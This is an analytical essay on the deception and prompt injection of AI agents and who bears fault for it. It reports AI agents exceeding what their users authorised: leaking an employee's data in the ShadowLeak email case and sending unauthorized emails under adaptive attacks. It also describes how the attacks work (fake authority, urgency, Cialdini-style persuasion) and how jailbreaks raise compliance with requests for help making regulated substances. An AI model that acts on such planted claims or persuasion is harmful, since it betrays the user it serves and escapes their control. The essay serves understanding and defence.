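# Should manipulating an AI agent count as a flaw in the agent or in its users?

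## What it means to deceive an AI agent, and who could be at fault

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email, a browser or a payment account, to carry out tasks for someone. It has to read what other people write, and some of them write to turn it against the person it serves. Security staff call the human version social engineering, which means using deception or pressure, rather than breaking software, to get someone to act against their own or their employer's interest. The definitions in the *social engineering* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, centre on tricking people into revealing information such as a password. Deceiving an agent can do more damage, because a stranger may also talk it into making payments, deleting files or forwarding messages.

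An attack on an AI agent can involve several parties. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds it into a product or workflow and usually gives it a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any input from users or outsiders. The user gives the agent a task. The attacker may be an outsider or, in some cases, the user. One company can hold more than one of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and an employer that connects a ready-made assistant to its staff's mailboxes is also a deployer of a sort. The companies' own terms differ from these. OpenAI calls a customer who builds on its models a "developer", and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls that customer an "operator".

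### The employee-data email

A 2025 case shows how these roles relate. Researchers at the security company Radware found that an email could make Deep Research, a ChatGPT function that works through many sources on the user's behalf, leak private data from a connected Gmail account. They reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

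The attacker's email looked like routine staff business. It followed up on restructuring materials, mentioned a meeting the previous Thursday, and listed tasks such as finalising job descriptions. The list also included a passage addressed to any assistant that might be processing the mailbox. The passage claimed that the assistant was authorised to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to a compliance system, which actually belonged to the attacker.

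OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the agent carried out the harmful action in 50% of attempts. The user in that test had asked for deep research on the day's emails, covering every source that might be relevant to the process for new employees. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) also reports a success rate of roughly half, but for a plain version of the attack. The rate rose considerably once the researchers added urgency and made the destination look like a compliance check. The email that OpenAI reprints already includes the compliance pretext, so the two accounts are not fully consistent. The 50% is best read as a rough figure for one email, one product and one request, and it comes from researchers' tests rather than actual thefts. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) states that the company had not yet seen attackers adopt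 the technique on any significant scale.

### The forms of deception

Phishing is a form of social engineering that NIST describes as a fraudulent solicitation, by email or website, from someone posing as a legitimate business or reputable person. Pretexting relies on an invented identity or story. *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes pretexting without using the word, in its account of an attacker who claims to be a new employee, a repair person or a researcher and may even offer credentials. Prompt injection is specific to AI. A third party places text in what an agent reads, and the text makes the agent do something its user did not ask for. The employee-data email was all three. It posed as a colleague's message, invented a meeting and an authorization, and worked on the assistant rather than the employee.

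An AI agent is deceived when someone gives it a false statement, it acts as it would if the statement were true, and the person it serves is worse off. This definition doesn't require a theory of machine belief. Some attacks barely meet it because they rely on orders. OpenAI recounts that in early prompt injections, an attacker might add a direct order to a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed. A developer can train a model to disregard orders from strangers, but the employee-data email also made false claims, that a compliance system existed at a certain address and that the assistant had clearance to use it. Even a model that ignores every order in an email has to use the information in it, because that information is what the user wants. This makes it harder to object to an agent's persuadability, meaning how far its actions change with what others say, true or false, than to its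 obedience.

### When the user does the manipulating

In all of these cases the user is the victim. People often confuse them with cases in which the user manipulates the agent. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates the two by who the attacker is. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's primary user. One example is a jailbreak, a request by which a user gets a model to break its own rules. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and in many cases the primary user is harmed.

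OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an example in which the user is the manipulator. A dealer has set up a chatbot to sell cars from a catalogue, and a customer orders it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. Under the Spec, the model should decline. If it agrees, the dealer, as deployer, bears the loss, and the user is clearly at fault because the manipulation was deliberate, whereas the employee whose inbox leaked was careless at most.

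Inconsistent terminology makes the confusion worse. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for attacks written by the user, while OpenAI reserves "prompt injection" for attacks by third parties. The narrower use is better for questions of fault because it distinguishes cases where the user is the attacker from cases where the user is a victim.

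Some cases are less clear. In another of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary, without noticing that its last line tells the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. The malicious instruction is then part of the user's own message. In a further example, the user tells the assistant to follow whatever an internal wiki page says, and someone has tampered with the page. The user has authorized instructions they have not read. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask in both cases, which seems right, but the user contributed more to the problem than the employee in Radware's test did.

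### Where the email could have been stopped

The developer controls the model, and by OpenAI's own standard the model went wrong. The *Model Spec* gives no authority to instructions in tool outputs or quoted text unless someone with authority delegates it. One violation it lists is close to what happened with the email: an assistant puts a user's social security number into a web address because a page recommended doing so. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) likewise treats instructions in an email that a user shares as information to take into account, which the model need not obey. Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. OpenAI also reports that most attacks of this type on ChatGPT now fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. In its experience, filters that screen incoming text for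 attacks do less well, because detecting a well-made attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A deployer could have written into the system prompt that no email may authorize the release of personal data. The deployer in this case was OpenAI again; if a bank built an assistant on someone else's model, the deployer would be the bank. Such a rule is easy to add but probably weak. NIST notes that language models do not receive data and instructions in separate channels, so the deployer's rule and the attacker's email reach the model as parts of one text. The rule's protection therefore depends on how well the model has been trained to follow it over the email.

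Permissions are a different kind of barrier because they do not depend on the model's judgement. The agent could read private mail and send requests to any web address. Without the second ability, it could not have leaked the data by this route. OpenAI decided to offer the two abilities together, the employer could decide whether staff might use them, and the employee connected the mailbox. Radware advises organisations to set separate permissions for reading and acting. The employer could not have detected the leak by monitoring its own network, because the request came from OpenAI's servers and left no trace on the employer's systems.

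The product's maker designs the confirmation step, and the user carries it out. In Radware's tests, the data left without the employee clicking anything or being asked, so the employee had no chance to become suspicious. OpenAI has since described a mechanism called Safe Url, which detects when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and either shows the user the information and asks for approval or blocks the transfer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* argues that human approval should stay mandatory for payments and data exports. But an employee asked to approve sending a name and address to a "compliance" site still has to recognize an ordinary phishing attempt, only at a later stage. OpenAI also warns that too many trivial confirmations could get users into the habit of approving everything.

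The last of the five places is the wording of the task, where the user had the most control. OpenAI tells users that a very broad instruction, such as one to review their emails and take whatever action is needed, makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model, and that specific requests are safer but no guarantee. The request in the test was broad, but it was for research and did not invite the agent to act on anything. According to Radware, an employee who asked only for a summary of the day's emails would have been exposed in the same way. Better wording therefore probably would not have made much difference.

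### Cause, blame, prevention and payment

"Fault" covers at least four relations to a harm, and they need not fall on the same party.

The leak would not have happened if the attacker had not written the email, the employee had not started the task, or the agent had not sent the data. But a party is to blame only if it ought to have acted differently. *Claude's Constitution* treats blame as a matter of degree. It tells the model to weigh, among other things, whether it would cause a harm directly or only help someone else cause it, and whether it was deceived into acting. It also states that an operator or user who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. That passage is about the people a model works for, but the same reasoning applies to an outsider. The constitution also holds a model to a higher standard for what it does unasked than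 for what it does on instruction. This distinction fits the case less well, because the agent in Radware's test did act on an instruction, but from someone with no right to give one.

We can judge who was able to prevent a harm without first deciding who is to blame for it. OpenAI controlled the model, the product's system prompt and the design of the confirmation step, and it shared control of the permissions. It was also the party that could repair the flaw once it knew about it. The employer could have kept the feature switched off, but the employee could have done very little.

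The party that pays for an incident may not be the one at fault. Radware lists breaches of privacy law, reputational damage and later fraud as possible consequences for an affected business, so the employer may well be the first to pay, even though it could not see the leak. Contracts can also shift responsibility. Operators who accept Anthropic's usage policies take on responsibility for the appropriate use of Claude on their platforms, whatever they did or failed to do in a given incident.

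The agent counts only as a cause of the leak. It has no money, and nobody gains much by blaming it. Calling the leak a flaw in the agent is therefore a claim about whoever trained it or gave it its powers.

### Defect, training target or irreducible property

There are three broad answers to what kind of flaw this is.

One view is that persuadability is a design defect, because someone built a product that lets a stranger's text trigger actions under the user's authority, and could have built it differently. In its remark about the missing separate channels, NIST likens the problem to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a website's database runs a visitor's input as a command. The comparison lends some support to this view because programmers know how to prevent SQL injection.

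Another view is that persuadability is a lack of skill that training can correct. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human agent does, though it compares today's agents to customer-service staff, whom the public will sometimes mislead.

The remaining answer is that no one can entirely prevent prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from the confused deputy, a program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority for them. OpenAI comes close to this view, writing that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, called the comparison with scams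 misleading.

The answers lead to different expectations. In the table, an "adaptive attack" is one that the attacker revises based on how the target responded, and "residual risk" is the risk that remains after the available protections are in place.

| If persuadability is... | Differences between models | Effect of training | Effect of controls outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a design defect | Matter less than differences between products; one model can be safe in one product and unsafe in another | Modest, since the fault lies in the construction | Large; a better design ends most of the harm |
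| a training target | Large, and in line with how well each developer trained against deception | Large, and it holds against attacks the model has never met | Useful for now, less necessary as models improve |
| an irreducible property | Real, but no model reaches zero | Lower success rates on familiar attacks, with adaptive attackers winning some of the ground back | Less damage from each success, with some residual risk |

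The employee-data email does not show which of these explanations is correct. One would expect a 50% success rate from a badly built product, a half-trained model, or a good model facing a determined liar. The patch does not identify the cause either, because stopping one reported attack is possible in all three cases. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, has become better at resisting direct prompt injection, where the user is the attacker, but this also leaves the cause unclear. Better evidence would come from adaptive attacks on models that developers have trained to resist manipulation, and from comparing the same model under different permissions.

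Two of the answers can both be true. Suppose no amount of training can stop manipulation from sometimes succeeding. If a company knows this and still lets an agent send staff records to an unknown address without anyone's approval, it has made a design choice, and knowing that the model would sometimes be fooled makes that choice harder to defend.

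## Arguments that no agent can be made immune to persuasion

People who call an agent's persuadability irreducible may mean one of three things: that no method guarantees zero failures, that the failure rate cannot fall below some level above zero, or that the rate cannot fall without making the agent less useful. A developer could reduce successful manipulation to one in a billion attempts and still be unable to guarantee that the next attempt will fail. If one in a billion were the lowest achievable rate, that limit would hardly matter to users. An agent that never acts on anything it reads is guaranteed to have a failure rate of zero, so the first two claims are only interesting for an agent that still does its job.

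### Why databases can separate data from instructions

David C's argument, published in December 2025, starts from the parameterised query, the fix for SQL injection. When a customer types a name into a website, the programmer's code sends the name to the database separately from the command that uses it. The database doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it treats whatever the customer typed as a name and can't run it as a command. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

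A language model has no such place. It receives a single run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. David C imagines a recruiter who tells a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides an instruction to approve the CV inside it. Nothing in the prediction step itself marks the recruiter's instruction as an order and the candidate's as material to score. Developers can train the model to favour the recruiter, put markers around the CV, or screen it for suspicious phrases. David C argues that these measures all add a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

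That is why the post calls models "inherently confusable". A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority each request carries, but a language model has no equally dependable record to check. David C's advice is to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider keeping language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

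The post says in one place that the risk "can't be mitigated", and in another that there is only "a good chance" that it never will be in the way SQL injection was. The argument supports only the weaker claim. Next-token prediction describes how a model produces its output, and it puts no obvious limit on what the prediction can take into account. A model that perfectly predicted what a loyal assistant would write next would ignore the candidate's hidden sentence. So it matters whether trained models keep track of who said what.

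Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether several chat models use labels to identify where text comes from. The labels mark text as the user's, a tool's (such as a browser's), or the model's own reasoning. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise these labels from a model's internal activity. They put identical text under every label, so the probes could learn only the trace that the label itself left. Then they ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. The probes gave the model's reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct labels, 83% when the researchers removed the labels, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's. In that last case, the way the text sounded had overridden its label.

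Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate also rose with this confusion, from 2% where the probes measured the least to 70% where they measured the most. The result is good evidence for David C's description of current models, but weaker evidence that the condition is permanent, since confusion that varies this much from one text to another might well respond to training. Ye and colleagues are doubtful about current training, which they think mostly teaches models to recognise known attacks.

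### What the impossibility proofs assume

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical argument that training cannot make a model safe against every prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved source and α is its share before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but by the theorem, as long as α is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋.

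The proof works by shifting the odds. An attacker writes sentences that are much more likely to come from P₋ than from P₊. Each one multiplies the relative weight of P₋ by a factor of about e^β, where β measures how easily one can tell the two sources apart. The number of sentences that suffices is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where ε is how far the result may fall short of the target level of bad behavior. Because α enters only through its logarithm, training buys less protection than one might expect. Wolf and colleagues estimated values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β in Meta's LLaMA models. At the low end of both ranges, the ill-behaved source has a share of about one in 65 million, and with ε at 0.1 a little over four sentences are enough. Making that source a thousand times rarer would add fewer than two sentences. A deployer's system prompt helps in the same limited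 way. In an experiment with Llama 2, an instruction to behave well delayed the collapse by about one sentence.

The theorem assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable however long the prompt grows, that P₋ stays bad whatever comes before it, and that the model's weights do not change in use. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used specially trained models as stand-ins. The theorem does not cover cases where training removes a behavior altogether, the deployer caps the length of prompts, or something outside the model blocks the action.

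The framework also assumes that every sentence has a fixed score for good or bad behavior, which matters more for deceived agents. Whether an agent behaves well by sending an employee's name and address to a compliance system depends on whether the system exists or a thief invented it. The theorem fits jailbreaks, where the user wants the model to do something it should recognize as wrong, but a deceived agent may do exactly what a well-behaved agent would do if the lie were true.

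Filters around the model also have limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are serious computational barriers to filtering out harmful prompts and outputs. David C makes the practical point that an attacker can rephrase a forbidden sentence in endless ways. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures and defences, found that existing methods reduce the risk of prompt injection but do not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees "challenging".

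Guarantees exist where the model no longer makes the decision. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that removing the exploitable tools as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted is enough to stop a limited class of injections. So the claim that "no method guarantees zero failures" is well supported for a model left to judge what it reads, but false for some systems built around such a model.

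### Whether the failure rate has a floor

A missing guarantee is compatible with failures so rare that nobody ever sees one. A floor needs a separate argument, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, supply one. They ask how well anything could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

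½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of representations are distributed identically to 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even a perfect judge mislabels 1% of cases. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap at all.

The overlap is obvious for single words, because "the" has the same code whoever wrote it. But a model's response to a document depends on representations computed from the whole context, and Pant and colleagues assume, but do not derive, that these overlap too. They also don't say how large the overlap is, so the floor could be 1% or one in a billion. They exclude designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that have a program outside the model authorize tools.

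Their definition of security is also narrower than it first appears. It requires an agent to make the same decision about tools when two wordings have the same meaning. An agent could meet that requirement perfectly and still act on every well-told lie, as long as it did so however the lie was worded.

Tests can't prove that every agent has some minimum failure rate, though they can rule out a high one. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a fair and independent sample of what the agent will meet, a true failure rate of 2.3% would produce no failures about one time in twenty, and real attackers don't draw their attempts from a test set. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts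 succeeded 2.0% of the time, against 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These results make it hard to believe in a minimum of several percent, but they can't show whether there is a minimum of one in ten thousand.

Even a low success rate matters because attackers can try again. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the attacker makes 100 independent tries. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries raises it back to about 63%.

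That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. VentureBeat reported on tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth and been close to 100% long before the 200th, so some situations evidently resisted repeated attacks. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. Any minimum level of vulnerability therefore probably depends on the setting as well as the model.

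Attempts on different victims may not be independent either, because a hundred companies may run copies of one agent, whereas a hundred employees differ in mood, experience and what they know about the supposed sender. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an email has a 1% chance of working and works on either every copy or none. A campaign against all hundred companies would average one victim, as it would if the attempts were independent, but 99 campaigns in 100 would achieve nothing and the other would hit every company at once. An insurer or a bank would regard that as a different risk even though the success rate is the same.

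### Openness to reasons and openness to lies

The claim that making an agent safer must make it less useful has a source in psychology that predates language models. A good assistant changes its plans when it learns that a meeting has moved or that a manager has approved a payment. An assistant that acts on a true report of the approval, as it should, will also act on a false report that looks the same.

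People face the same difficulty. Dan Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans depend so heavily on what others tell them that they have developed mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which assess both the source and the content. Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory that people ordinarily assume others are honest until something triggers suspicion. This habit serves them well because most of what people say to each other is honest, but it leaves them open to the occasional liar. The two accounts differ over how watchful people are, but it would not be sensible to doubt everything under either one.

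Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make this reasoning precise in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The approval could be real or invented by an attacker, and everything the agent can see, including the results of any checks it has made, could be identical in both cases. The agent must then pay with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of wrongly paying the attacker is p, and its chance of wrongly refusing the honest claimant is 1 − p. These always add up to 1, so an agent that pays only 5% of such forgeries will refuse 95% of the genuine claims that look identical to them.

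Of all these results, this one bears most directly on persuasion. It makes no assumption about how language models work, and it applies equally to a human clerk in the accounts department. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make clear that the result is conditional. They don't prove that every deployment contains such a pair of situations, and the agent can sometimes tell the two apart with extra verification, such as looking up the approval in a system the attacker cannot write to or asking the department head.

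Their main experiment tested an assistant without such checks. An attacking model revised its emails over up to 15 rounds against an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had authorized it only to read. The assistant sent an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. However, its standing instructions told it to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first, which ruled out the simplest check. The 96.7% therefore best describes an agent that has to decide alone, as some companies want their agents to do.

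### Selective vigilance

The usual reply to the psychological argument is that nobody has to be equally suspicious of everything. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan give the example of a drive-through restaurant. If a customer orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer, the worker serves the food but refuses to hand over the money. The worker knows what customers normally ask for, who is asking and what the job allows, and also relies on instinct, experience of other people and workplace procedures. Workers also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and perhaps fetch the manager when something feels off.

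On this account, language models reduce these layers of context to similarity between texts, and they tend to answer when they should express doubt. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current models are far more gullible than people, but they don't claim that people are immune to manipulation. In a series of hoaxes during the 1990s and 2000s, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees.

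The essay calls prompt injection "unsolvable" in one place, but a more careful passage treats overconfidence and eagerness to please as choices made in training, and the missing interruption reflex as an engineering deficiency. It leaves open whether anyone can build an immune model that takes trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel. If this is right, a good part of the gullibility can be corrected, even if some of it turns out to be permanent.

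Some evidence suggests that agents can become more selective. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a user let the agent handle a certain kind of request from a certain person, who later asked for something outside that permission. Without any history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these out-of-scope requests. After seeing examples of legitimate requests, it carried out 7.0%. With or without these examples, agents across the models tested completed more than nine in ten permitted requests. In a further test, a colleague's email combined an authorized task with a request to send an unauthorized message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases, and in none after the user stated that external communication needed approval. The same statement reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

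Those two tests can't show how well selectivity would work against a liar, because nobody was trying to deceive the agents. The tests do contradict the general claim that failures can't be reduced without making agents less useful. That trade-off becomes unavoidable only after an agent has used all the evidence it can get, and these agents were far from doing so.

Indiscriminate suspicion can do more harm than people expect, because malicious messages are rare and most alarms can therefore be false. Suppose a company's agents read 50,000 messages, of which 5 are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious messages but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will probably catch all five, but it will also flag about 500 harmless messages, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. If the company blocks everything flagged, it loses about 500 legitimate messages. If a person spends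 a minute checking each one, the work takes more than eight hours, and the person learns to expect false alarms.

Assuming a 99% detector is generous when the lies are well written. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's detectors on 8,400 emails, arranged in pairs that differed by a single clause. In one email of each pair, that clause falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They were given only the email, not what the user had authorized, so they could not check the claim.

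Checking only risky requests reduces the number of false alarms. Suppose that only 500 of the 50,000 messages ask the agent to pay, send or delete something, and that all 5 malicious ones are among them. The same detector, applied only to those 500, raises about 5 false alarms, and half of its alarms are real. The agent can read the other 49,500 messages without interruption. Schneier and Raghavan still expect a tradeoff, and suggest as a rule of thumb that an agent can have only two of three qualities: fast, smart and secure. This fits the refund example fairly well, since a phone call to the department head takes time but has very few other drawbacks.

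### Why an unavoidable failure rate does not settle fault

Mick McNeil, head of Deliverance AI, told The Next Web that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, reports the company's view that a bank is still responsible when its agent fails. This position suits a vendor that would rather its customers bore the loss, but it is consistent.

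Some attacks will inevitably succeed, but it doesn't follow that nobody could have prevented a particular one. A bank that can't stop every forged approval might still have stopped the one for $200,000 by telephoning the customer. A successful attack also doesn't necessarily mean anyone was at fault, since a company can make every reasonable check and still lose money to an exceptionally good forgery.

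Two companies could run the same model with the same 1% failure rate. One lets the agent pay up to $50 without approval, and the other lets it empty the account. The model is equally easy to persuade at both companies, but the second company's permissions make a single successful lie ruinous.

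## Controlled experiments on persuasion in people and in models

Psychologists were running experiments on persuasion long before AI agents existed, and researchers who test language models have borrowed much of their vocabulary. Most of it comes from Robert Cialdini, whose 1984 book *Influence* described six principles that lead people to agree to requests. People defer to experts and officials (authority) and try to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to (commitment). They do more for people they like (liking) and return favours (reciprocity). They want what is about to run out (scarcity, which in work on phishing also covers urgency) and take their cue from what others do (social proof). Cialdini later added a seventh principle, unity, the pull of a shared identity such as family.

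The categories overlap. The review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes a later scheme that combines Cialdini's list with research on scams into five principles, one of which merges commitment with reciprocity. An email from someone posing as a friendly colleague and asking for something the recipient supposedly promised could count as commitment, liking or unity. Results reported by principle therefore depend partly on who assigns the labels.

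### Authority over the telephone

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a caller telephone hospital nurses, pose as a doctor they did not know, and tell them to give a patient 20 mg of a fictitious drug called Astroten. The caller promised to sign for the drug later. Of the 22 nurses, 21 would have given it. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, this would have broken three hospital rules: the instruction came by telephone, the dose was above the maximum on the box, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. About half of those who complied had noticed that the dose was too high.

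The result shows that a stranger with a title could get nurses to do something dangerous. Every nurse received the same call, so it doesn't show how much the title contributed. The nurses had no chance to consult each other and could not have known the drug. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with Valium, which nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a page of student notes. The researchers changed both conditions at once, so we can't tell which mattered more. But obedience fell from 95% to 11% without anyone teaching the nurses to distrust doctors.

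Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments varied the situation much more. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 volunteers, of whom 43.6% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Eight features of the situation affected the result, including how directive and legitimate the experimenter was, how far away the experimenter stood, and whether other people pressed the volunteer to disobey. The effect of authority evidently depends on the situation, so a rate measured in one experiment can't simply be applied to an office or to email.

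### Fake websites and messages from friends

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (*Why Phishing Works*, 2006) showed 22 university staff and students a series of websites and asked which were fake. Participants were wrong about 40% of the time on the 19 sites that counted towards the score, even though they knew they were looking for fakes. The most convincing fake copied a bank's homepage at an address with two v's in place of a w, and 20 of the 22 thought it was real. Participants also mistook real sites for fakes. 77% of them judged a genuine page from the broker E*Trade to be fraudulent; the page was plain because it was designed for phones.

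Another fake of the same bank fooled only 32% of participants. It carried urgent anti-fraud warnings and asked for a lot of personal data, but its address was also a bare string of numbers, so the warnings may not have been what gave it away. *Deceit and Deception*, a larger user study, found that overemphasising security concerns could make material seem significantly less authentic, which supports the idea that the warnings played a part.

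People in those studies judged what they saw, but *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) measured what people did when they didn't know they were being tested. In 2005 the researchers emailed Indiana University students in the name of a friend identified from social networking sites. The email linked to a site outside the university that asked for the student's university password. The researchers checked each password with the university's system and did not store it.

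Among students who received the message from a "friend", 72% (349 of 487) entered a valid password, compared with 16% (15 of 94) in a control group who received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address (Hoffman, 2007). Changing the apparent sender made the attack about four and a half times as successful. Neither figure is a good estimate for the general public, because the researchers chose students who had disclosed a lot about themselves online, and the university address helped even the stranger's email.

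Jagatic and colleagues compare their result with a test at the West Point military academy, in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link in an email from a fictitious colonel. That figure counts clicks rather than passwords, so it doesn't show that a colonel is more persuasive than a friend. None of these experiments compared authority with urgency while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show which works better on people.

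### Persuading a model to break its rules

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, made that kind of controlled comparison with models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (PNAS, May 2026). They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning enabled, so the models worked through each request before answering it. In each conversation, the researchers asked the model for help making a regulated substance, which it should refuse to give.

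For each principle, the researchers wrote two prompts of similar length, tone and context, only one of which used the principle. In the authority pair, one request came from a famous scientist and the other from a stranger. They ran each combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompts 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another model graded the answers as no help, partial help or full instructions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters. Compliance, which included partial help, rose from 35.3% without persuasion to 51.3% with it.

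| Principle | Compliance without it | Compliance with it | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

The average rise is well established for these prompts. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Some rises were very large. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request about a steroid went from 6% to 66% when the person asking changed from an unknown woman to "your sister", according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*.

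The ranking of the principles is much less certain, and Meincke and colleagues warn against treating it as general. It is hard to interpret because compliance with the prompts without persuasion, which were supposed to be neutral, ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than even commitment produced. In the published examples, the neutral prompt for commitment is the request alone, and it succeeded 47% of the time. When the request came from a stranger in a short story, the rate was 23%, and when it came from a sister, the rate was 45%. The sister may have persuaded the models, or the stranger may have made them less willing to comply and the sister only brought compliance back to about the rate for the request alone.

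The researchers also disguised some of the persuasion. According to Meincke and Shapiro in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), compliance falls sharply when newer models detect a tactic. To create time pressure, the researchers had to hide a countdown to a scheduled reboot in a list of dull technical details. The 16-point rise therefore measures persuasion by someone who took care to hide it, and an obvious attempt could well have lowered compliance.

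The absolute rates are a poor guide to how often models give dangerous help, because the researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. All the prompts were in English. The comparison with older models is also imperfect. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, found a rise from 33% to 72% in GPT-4o mini, but that model was smaller and did not reason before answering, and one of the two requests was only for a mild insult. Newer models are probably harder to persuade, though not necessarily by as much as the fall from 39 points to 16 suggests.

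### Why persuasion might work on a model

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models. They think the most plausible explanation starts with the training text, in which people repeatedly defer to experts, return favours and treat family more leniently than strangers. A model that learns to continue this text learns these patterns too. Human raters then reward answers that seem polite and cooperative, which teaches the model to give way to social pressure as socially competent people do.

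Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model became more likely to do something when told that people in a survey said it should, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. This fits the account above, because human writing contains many examples of people following other people and very few of anyone following a poll of machines.

The researchers also infer that the susceptibility lies beneath explicit reasoning, because it persisted when the models reasoned. The experiment can't establish this. All three models reasoned throughout, so it can't show how much more susceptible they would have been without reasoning. If the explanation from training is right, further training might reduce the effect, but Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that it would be surprising if the problem ever disappeared completely.

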